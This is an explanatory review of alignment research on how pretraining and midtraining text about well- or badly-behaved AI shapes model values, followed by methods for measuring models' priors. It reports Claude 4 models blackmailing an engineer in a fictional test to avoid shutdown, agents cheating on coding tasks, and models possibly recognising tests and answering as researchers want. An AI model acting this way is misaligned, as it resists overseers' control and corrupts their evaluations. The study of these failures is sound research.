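The documents about good behaviour had by far the largest effect, and it carried over to questions that had no matching documents. The documents about bad behaviour had a small effect that did not carry over to such questions. Perhaps ordinary web text already contains so much about dangerous AI that adding a little more makes hardly any difference.

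Tice and colleagues then gave all four models the same chat training, which included examples of safe behaviour. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model whose earlier training included text about well-behaved AI chose the bad action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary text. The difference therefore lasted through more than two million training conversations and 270,000 comparisons.

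The model trained on text about badly behaved AI also did better after chat training than the one trained on ordinary text. This doesn't fit the simple idea that models imitate whatever AI behaviour their training text describes. Tice and colleagues suggest that a model with a clear representation of bad behaviour may be easier to train not to behave badly. If so, a pretrained model's tendencies can be a poor guide to its behaviour after further training.

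Adding the documents only in the last 1% of pretraining, with about a tenth as much text, gave a result within two percentage points of adding them throughout. However, the documents didn't protect the models from emergent misalignment when Tice and colleagues later fine-tuned the models on narrow bad examples. The researchers also trained on each version of the pretraining data only once, because a run took about 20,000 hours on an advanced chip. Chance could explain some of the smaller differences in the table, though it seems unlikely to explain the fall from 45% to 9%.

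### What was left after reasoning training

Tice and colleagues tested small models on multiple-choice questions and didn't train them to reason at length. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026) reports a similar experiment under conditions closer to those of a commercial product. The experiment used three copies of a model similar to o4-mini, a reasoning model that OpenAI released in 2025. One copy trained on 230,000 of the documents about well-behaved AI, or about 340 million tokens. Another trained on the same number about badly behaved AI, and the third skipped this stage. All three then went through reinforcement learning on mathematics, coding and reasoning problems, with no safety training.

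On Tice and colleagues' own questions, the three copies still scored in the expected order, but the differences were smaller, and they were smaller again on the textbook questions. On most tests in ordinary chat, including a deception test that used real ChatGPT conversations, the two copies trained on text about AI got similar scores. The copy trained on text about good AI did better on a blackmail test, while the one trained on text about bad AI did better on a test of concern for people's long-term wellbeing. When the models acted as agents, for example on coding tasks they could pass only by cheating, the three copies' average scores did not differ significantly.

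After reasoning training, the finished models still differed on questions close to the bad documents, but the documents' influence was missing in less similar situations. Part of the effect had therefore lasted, although OpenAI's researchers say that the effects tended to disappear with this training. This means a tendency can last a long time while affecting only a very narrow range of situations.

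The amount of text probably isn't the main reason the results differ. Tice and colleagues got a large effect with about 500 million tokens at the end of pretraining, which isn't much more than OpenAI used, although a stronger model might need more. OpenAI's researchers suggest that training on text about either kind of AI may have made alignment more prominent to the model. That would explain why both copies did at least as well as the third on every chat test.

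### Why did Model Spec Midtraining work?

Midtraining had large effects in the experiments by Li and colleagues. The most important difference from OpenAI's experiments may be the training that came after the documents. Li and colleagues fine-tuned on answers that fitted the spec, while OpenAI trained on mathematics and code.

As the cheese experiment suggested, fine-tuning on answers that match the documents is evidence that the model is the AI they describe. Correct solutions to equations provide no such evidence, because a well-behaved AI and a badly behaved one would give the same solutions. An ideal Bayesian that already believed it was the AI in the documents, and would behave accordingly, would therefore still believe this after training on any number of equations. If OpenAI's models had never connected the documents with their own behaviour, reasoning training would have had little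 to erase outside the situations the documents described.

The tests also differed. Li and colleagues' spec directly addressed the motive behind their main safety test, whereas OpenAI's tests covered many kinds of behaviour that the documents didn't mention. Reinforcement learning might also weaken a tendency that an ideal Bayesian would keep, because it can change a network's weights even when its problems have nothing to do with values. To tell these explanations apart, researchers could take OpenAI's midtrained copies, fine-tune them all on the same examples of good behaviour and then repeat the reasoning training.

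### Falling back on pretraining

In Anthropic's *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) investigated why Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed an engineer in a fictional scenario to avoid being shut down. The models' safety training had consisted almost entirely of chat, with hardly any examples of a model using tools or acting by itself. Kutasov and colleagues concluded that in situations this training didn't cover, the models fell back on what they had learned in pretraining about how an AI in such a story would behave.

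One sign of this was that Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often in a similar test when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. Safety training seems to have tied good behaviour partly to the Claude character. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, a shorter account of the same work, adds that when the team ran a reduced version of the old safety training on a smaller model, the rate of misbehaviour fell only slightly and levelled off early.

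Training Claude on scenarios very similar to the test, with answers in which it behaved well, reduced misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. When the answers also discussed the ethical reasons for the choice, the rate fell to about 3%. Kutasov and colleagues then trained Claude on conversations in which a *user* faces an ethical dilemma and Claude gives thoughtful advice. Three million tokens of this data worked about as well as some 85 million tokens of scenarios resembling the test, and the model trained on the advice also did better on a broader assessment of its behaviour.

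They also tried to change the model's defaults. Before chat training, they trained it on documents about Claude's constitution (Anthropic's account of how Claude should behave) and on stories about admirable AI characters. Training on a large set of these texts reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, even though none of the stories was about blackmail.

To see whether such gains last, Kutasov and colleagues trained four versions of a small Claude model on different documents and chats, then gave all four the same reinforcement learning for harmlessness. All four improved, and those that started out better behaved stayed ahead. Early differences can therefore persist even when later training rewards the behaviour in question. But this was an easier test of persistence than OpenAI's, in which the later training rewarded only correct solutions. Kutasov and colleagues also don't expect their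 methods to stop a model from learning to cheat if its later training rewards cheating.

Anthropic's interpretability team was less hopeful in December 2026. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Some of Kutasov and colleagues' own results fit this description. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had trained on scenarios resembling the blackmail test, almost never blackmailed anyone, but it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations very unlike those scenarios. Even Opus 4.5 gave different answers about its values depending on whether it was asked "what does Claude think" or "what do you think".

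## Can a model's priors be measured?

Asking a model about its values isn't a dependable way to measure its priors, because the wording of the question can change the answer. Researchers have developed indirect methods. Some infer the priors from a model's answers, while others examine its weights or repeat its training many times. Most were designed for coin tosses, grammar or handwritten digits, so using them to measure values takes some adapting.

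### Iterated learning

One method resembles the game of telephone. A learner sees some data, forms a hypothesis and uses it to produce new data. The next learner sees only those new data and does the same. As the chain gets longer, the original data matter less and the learners' inclinations matter more. Griffiths and Michael Kalish analysed chains of Bayesian learners who share a prior and who each choose a hypothesis with probability equal to its posterior. They showed that in a long enough chain, each hypothesis appears with a frequency equal to its prior probability.

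Suppose the learners give "prefers cheap" a prior of 0.8 and "prefers local" a prior of 0.2. Each learner sees one choice between a cheap import and an expensive local product, and such choices match the shopper's preference 90% of the time. After a cheap purchase, the posterior for "prefers cheap" is 0.973, and after a local one it is 0.308. The probability that the next learner picks "prefers cheap" therefore depends on what the last one picked:

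$$\text{after “cheap”: } 0.9 \times 0.973 + 0.1 \times 0.308 \approx 0.91$$

$$\text{after “local”: } 0.1 \times 0.973 + 0.9 \times 0.308 \approx 0.37$$

If we start many chains at "prefers local", 37% of them are at "prefers cheap" after one step, 57% after two and 77% after five. The share levels off at 80%, where as many chains leave "prefers cheap" as join it. This is the prior probability we gave "prefers cheap", and the share also settles there if all the chains start at "prefers cheap".

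The method also gives sensible results with people. Kalish, Griffiths and Stephan Lewandowsky had 32 chains of nine people learn how one quantity depends on another. By the end, 28 chains were producing a rising straight line and the other four a falling one, which agrees with earlier evidence that people expect such relationships.

In *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning*, Zhu and Griffiths (2024) tried to measure GPT-4's priors. To find its prior for men's lifespans, they gave it a man's current age and asked it to predict his lifespan. They then drew a new age at random between 1 and the answer, and asked again. They ran 100 of these chains for each question, each 12 steps long, with a new prompt at every step and no change to the model's weights.

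GPT-4's priors for lifespans, film lengths, cake baking times and other everyday quantities peaked in about the same places as people's. People tend to overestimate the reigns of pharaohs, and GPT-4's prior for these was more accurate. Zhu and Griffiths also used the chains to find GPT-4's prior about the strength of causes, then tested whether that prior predicted the model's answers to other causal questions. It did slightly better than a uniform prior on three of four measures, which is useful but modest support.

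### When a chain settles on the wrong answer

The proof requires learners who sample from their posterior. A learner in the shopper example who always picked the more probable hypothesis would copy the last purchase, because a single local purchase makes "prefers local" 69% probable. The chain would then spend half its time on each hypothesis, although the prior for "prefers cheap" is 0.8. With a prior of 0.95, a chain of such learners would never leave "prefers cheap" once it got there, and the estimated prior would be 1.

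In *Do Language Models Have Bayesian Brains?*, Cui and Yu (2025) think something similar explains one of the GPT-4 results. Zhu and Griffiths had shown GPT-4 the results of ten coin tosses, asked how many heads to expect in 100 more, and used the answer to generate the next ten. Most chains ended near all heads or all tails, which would be an implausible prior for coins. But a model that just repeats the proportion it has seen would produce the same pattern. Sooner or later ten tosses come up all heads or all tails, and after that the proportion can't change. If the chains start with seven heads out of ten, 70% of them get stuck at all heads and 30% at all tails.

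One check is to run chains from different starting points, because a chain that reveals a prior should end in the same place wherever it starts. Cui and Yu did this on six models. GPT-4o mini's results depended on the starting point, much as expected if it were copying. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3 Haiku settled around a fair coin wherever they started. GPT-4o ended at all heads from every starting point, but only because it avoided predicting zero heads, which left the chain one place to get stuck. So a chain can pass the check without revealing the model's prior about coins. On lifespans, all six models gave consistent results.

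Chains of freer text are harder still to interpret. In *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models*, Geng, Mohamed and colleagues (2026) had models repeatedly rephrase or translate their own output. Some chains settled into a few recurring sentences, while others kept producing new ones. In their analysis, whether diversity rose or fell depended on the first sentence and on the temperature, which controls how random the output is.

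### From coins to trust

Researchers have begun to use iterated learning to study social judgements. *Eliciting Trustworthiness Priors of Large Language Models via Economic Games* (2026) applies it to the Trust Game, in which one player sends money to another, who can return some of it or keep it all. The researchers showed GPT-4.1 the outcomes of five earlier interactions, used its response to generate the next five, and repeated this to form chains. The chains converged, and the resulting prior predicted the model's decisions in separate games where it had seen only one earlier interaction.

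This comes close to measuring values, but they are the values that the model attributes to other people. The same is true of the shopper chain if we run it with prompts. To learn which value a model would *acquire*, we need its prior during training, which may differ from the prior we measure with prompts. Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models*, taught artificial languages to 18 models with between 0.5 and 13 billion weights, either by fine-tuning them on example strings or by putting the same strings in a prompt. They then compared the probabilities that each model gave to other strings. The two methods led to similar probabilities when the model had only partly learned the language, but less similar ones as it learned more. The choice of symbols in the language also affected learning from a prompt but not fine-tuning.

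To build a chain for acquired values, researchers would have to fine-tune a fresh copy of the model at each step on the previous copy's choices. *Computational Explanations of Semantic Universals* (2026) describes a similar chain of small networks, in which Carcassi, Steinert-Threlkeld and Szymanik trained 300 generations of ten networks each on the meanings of words like "most". The networks had a bias towards monotone meanings. "At least three" is monotone because it stays true when we add more things, while "an even number of" is not. Chains that began with random meanings showed that a single network's bias could grow over the generations. *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* (2026) treats language models that train on their own output as chains of the same kind, and predicts that they too will amplify their biases. A chain of trained copies could therefore reveal a bias too slight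 to notice in one model, but might greatly overstate its strength.

### Counting bias in bits

Boopathy, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Model-agnostic Measure of Generalization Difficulty*, measure how much inductive bias a task requires. They consider all the hypotheses that fit the training data and ask what share of them also do well on new cases:

$$I = -\log_2 P(\text{generalises} \mid \text{fits the training data})$$

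If one fitting hypothesis in 1,024 generalises, the task needs 10 bits of bias.

Boopathy and colleagues could at first calculate only an upper limit, which for recognising handwritten digits was about 10¹⁶ bits. Boopathy, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Exact Computation of Inductive Bias*, estimated the number directly. They trained copies of a nine-layer network from different random weights and with the data in different orders, and recorded each copy's error on new cases. They fitted a curve to these errors and used it to work out how rarely a copy would reach a target error. They also made estimates for a much broader family of functions:

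| Task | Bits needed, broad family | Bits needed, neural networks |
|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pendulum | 29 | 1.0 |
| Handwritten digits | 2,568 | 37.6 |
| Small photographs | 2,670 | 327.3 |
| Characters seen only once before | 2,857 | 1,925.6 |

Once the learner is a neural network, recognising digits requires far less additional bias. The choice of architecture adds more in some cases. On photographs of house numbers, AlexNet supplied 67.5 bits of bias and DenseNet, a later network, supplied 507.1. On the digits, most of the architectures compared supplied almost none, because random members of the family did just as well.

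The larger figures depend on the curve being accurate. A figure of 37.6 bits means that about one trained network in 200 billion would reach the target, and nobody can train enough networks to check that.

To apply the measure to values, we can replace "generalises" with "acts on a particular value". For the random neurons that fitted the shopper's purchases, "only if both" needs 3.4 bits, or 2 if we count the four fitting rules equally. The measure always depends on which hypotheses we include and how we weight them. If we train a network many times, we can weight each result by how often it occurs, which is a natural choice. If 150 of 200 runs produced models that preferred cheap products and 50 produced models that preferred local ones, the odds would be 3 to 1, and we wouldn't need a curve.

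Rare values are hard to detect. If a dangerous value appears in one run out of 1,024, there is a 91% chance that it would not appear in any of a hundred runs.

### Finding a hidden penalty

Some training methods act as if they added a penalty to the loss. In *Estimating Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning*, Rudoler, Tan and colleagues (2026) recover such penalties by gradient matching. If training stops where the gradient of the loss is not zero, they assume that a hidden penalty has an equal and opposite gradient there.

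Suppose a network has one weight, *w*, and a loss of (*w* − 10)², and someone stops training early, when *w* is 8. The slope of the loss there is −4. If the hidden penalty has the form λ*w*², its slope at 8 is 16λ, which cancels the slope of the loss when λ is 0.25. Adding this penalty to the loss and training to the end also gives a weight of 8.

The method recovered penalties that Rudoler and colleagues had put into small networks, unless the penalties were very weak or very strong. It also matched the known theory of early stopping in linear regression. It did worse on dropout, which randomly switches off neurons during training. Networks trained with dropout to recognise digits had a median accuracy of 98.3%. When they replaced dropout with the penalty they had estimated, accuracy was 97.9%, the same as with neither. The formula they had tried, a simple penalty on large weights, evidently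 left out most of what dropout does.

Rudoler and colleagues leave language models to future work. A deeper problem for measuring values is that their method can miss a bias that comes from the starting weights. The cheap-or-local network, whose starting weights decided which product it preferred, finished training with zero error. The loss is flat there, so gradient matching would measure no penalty. Applying it along the training path would also find nothing, because each step went exactly in the direction set by the loss gradient.

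### The space around a solution

If training resembles a random draw of weights, we could measure a prior by the volume of weight space that each solution occupies. Drawing weights at random and counting how often each solution appears works only for tiny networks. For a larger network, we could start from the trained weights, move in random directions until the loss passes some limit, and estimate the volume from the distances. But volume grows as distance raised to the power of the number of weights. In a network with a million weights, a direction in which we can go 1% further adds about 10⁴³²¹ times as much to the estimate. Nearly all the volume may therefore lie in a few directions that we never sample.

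The local learning coefficient, λ in the free-energy formula, is easier to estimate because it describes how the volume shrinks and not how large it is. The usual method starts at a solution, takes many small, noisy training steps with a pull back towards the start, and records how much higher the loss is on average:

$$\hat\lambda = \frac{n}{\log n}\,\big(\text{average loss nearby} - \text{loss at the solution}\big)$$

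With 10,000 examples, the factor that multiplies the increase in loss is 1,086. If the loss near one solution averages 0.0046 above its minimum, λ is about 5. If the loss near another solution averages 0.0184 above its minimum, λ is about 20, so the first solution is simpler. Researchers have used this method on small Transformers, although the result can change with the step size and the strength of the pull toward the solution.

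To apply the coefficient to values, researchers need a solution for each value, but ordinary training on ambiguous data usually provides only one. They could train one copy of the model with a few extra examples that favour "cheap" and another with a few that favour "local", then measure both coefficients on the ambiguous data alone. Soligo and colleagues made a similar comparison when they measured stability to explain emergent misalignment. A coefficient describes the region around a solution, but it doesn't measure how likely training is to reach that solution from a given starting point.

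### What is easy to learn, and what a model expects

Another approach is to train a network on different kinds of data and see which it learns best. In *Information Locality as an Inductive Bias for Neural Language Models*, Someya, Svete and colleagues (2025) rearranged English sentences by fixed, reversible rules, such as reading them backwards or moving every second word to the front. This keeps the total uncertainty of the text the same but changes how well nearby words predict the next one. Transformers and LSTMs both did worse when nearby words were less informative, in the rearranged English and in artificial languages, so by this measure the two architectures share a bias.

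Researchers could do the same for values by training copies of a model on clear examples of one value or the other and counting how many examples each copy needs to learn it. A value that takes 100 examples is presumably favoured over one that takes 400. But that doesn't guarantee that the model would learn the favoured value from ambiguous data. The difference might also arise because one set of examples is clearer than the other.

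Akata, Voudouris and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Function Learning in Large Language Models*, inferred language models' priors from the models' predictions. They showed each model up to 49 points from an unknown curve and asked for the next value. They then calculated how probable the answers would be for Bayesian learners with different priors, some expecting smooth curves and others jagged ones. The answers best fitted the priors that expected jagged curves. Their main tests used Qwen3 models with 8 to 32 billion weights, and the largest model they tried had 70 billion.

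Part of this turned out to be an artefact. When Akata and colleagues ran the same test on a learner whose prior favoured smooth curves, its answers also seemed to fit a jagged prior better, because a jagged prior gives some probability to a wide range of answers. After a correction, the language models' answers sometimes fitted smoother priors, though the models still seemed to favour curves that vary over short distances. Fine-tuning on smooth curves moved their answers towards the smooth priors.

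Any measure of a value prior needs to be tested on models whose priors are known. *Social Priors* (2026) shows one way to make such models, by fine-tuning them on different descriptions of what AI users are like. Models trained on descriptions of antisocial users inferred bad intentions from 78% of harmless requests, compared with at most 2% for the others. Their judgments also changed less when they were shown a user's earlier requests. A method for measuring social priors should at least distinguish these models from the others.

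Discussions between models may offer another way to measure such priors. According to *Disentangling Interaction and Bias Effects in Opinion Dynamics of Large Language Models* (2025), opinions settled after one or two rounds. For most models, the strongest influence was a bias on the topic, which largely matched the opinion the model gave when prompted alone.

### An experiment to separate architecture from data

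A crossed experiment could show whether a value prior comes from the architecture, the pretraining text or chance, which none of these methods shows by itself. Researchers would pretrain each of several architectures on each of several bodies of text, repeating every pairing with different random seeds, which set the starting weights and the order of the data. They would fine-tune all the models on the same ambiguous examples, check that the models fit these equally well, and then test them on disambiguating examples.

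Here is an invented example with two architectures, A and B, and two bodies of text, one full of bargain hunting and the other of local pride. The numbers show how often the models choose a cheap import over an expensive local product, averaged over many seeds:

| | Bargain text | Local-pride text | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture A | 80% | 40% | 60% |
| Architecture B | 60% | 40% | 50% |
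| Average | 70% | 40% | 55% |

The architectures are each 5 points from the overall average of 55, and the texts are each 15 points from it. If these effects simply added up, architecture A with the bargain text would score 55 + 5 + 15 = 75. It scores 80, so the particular combination accounts for another 5 points, and the same is true, up or down, of the other three combinations. Suppose also that runs with the same architecture and text differ from one another with a standard deviation of 15 points. Squaring each figure gives its variance, and these add up:

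| Source of variation | Points | Variance | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture | 5 | 25 | 5% |
| Pretraining text | 15 | 225 | 45% |
| Combination of the two | 5 | 25 | 5% |
| Random seed | 15 | 225 | 45% |

Architecture's 5% share is an average. Architecture makes no difference after the local-pride text but a difference of 20 points after the bargain text. The shares also depend on what the researchers chose to compare. If the two texts had been half as far apart in their effect and nothing else had changed, the same architectures would have had a share of 7.5%.

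### Cost, wording and unexpected values

With five seeds for each combination, or 20 runs in all, the 10-point difference between the architectures would have a standard error of about 6.7 points, so it could easily be due to chance. Eighty runs would halve the standard error. Tice and colleagues needed roughly 20,000 chip-hours for each of their models, so 80 runs at that scale would take 1.6 million chip-hours. Eighty runs are feasible for small networks, and Yang and Park have pretrained far more than that.

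Fine-tuning each pretrained model several times takes less compute than pretraining more models, but it averages out only the chance differences that arise in fine-tuning. Researchers could also vary the text in midtraining instead of pretraining, as in the cheese experiment, but they would still have to set the architecture before pretraining.

The wording of the test questions could affect the results as much as any factor in the table. Researchers can treat it as another factor by asking each question in several ways and measuring how much the answers vary. If a model chose the cheap product when the question mentioned a "budget" and the local one when it mentioned a "neighbourhood", its answers might reflect the wording more than its priors.

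A capable model might also recognise a test and give the answer the researchers seem to want. Iterated learning seems especially exposed to this, because its prompts look like a psychology experiment and some are explicitly presented as one. Zhu and Griffiths's chains might then reveal a prior about how to behave in experiments. Measurements on weights don't depend on a model's answers in the same way, but researchers still have to identify which solution corresponds to which value, normally by testing behaviour. Small models trained from scratch are less likely to recognise a test, which is another reason to begin with them.

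A test built around two values can miss a third, just as a test for two grammatical rules can. A model that chose the cheap product half the time might have no preference, or it might be choosing whichever brand it had seen more often in pretraining. Researchers should therefore also vary the products' brand, packaging and order of presentation, and check whether any of these predicts the model's choices better than price or origin does.
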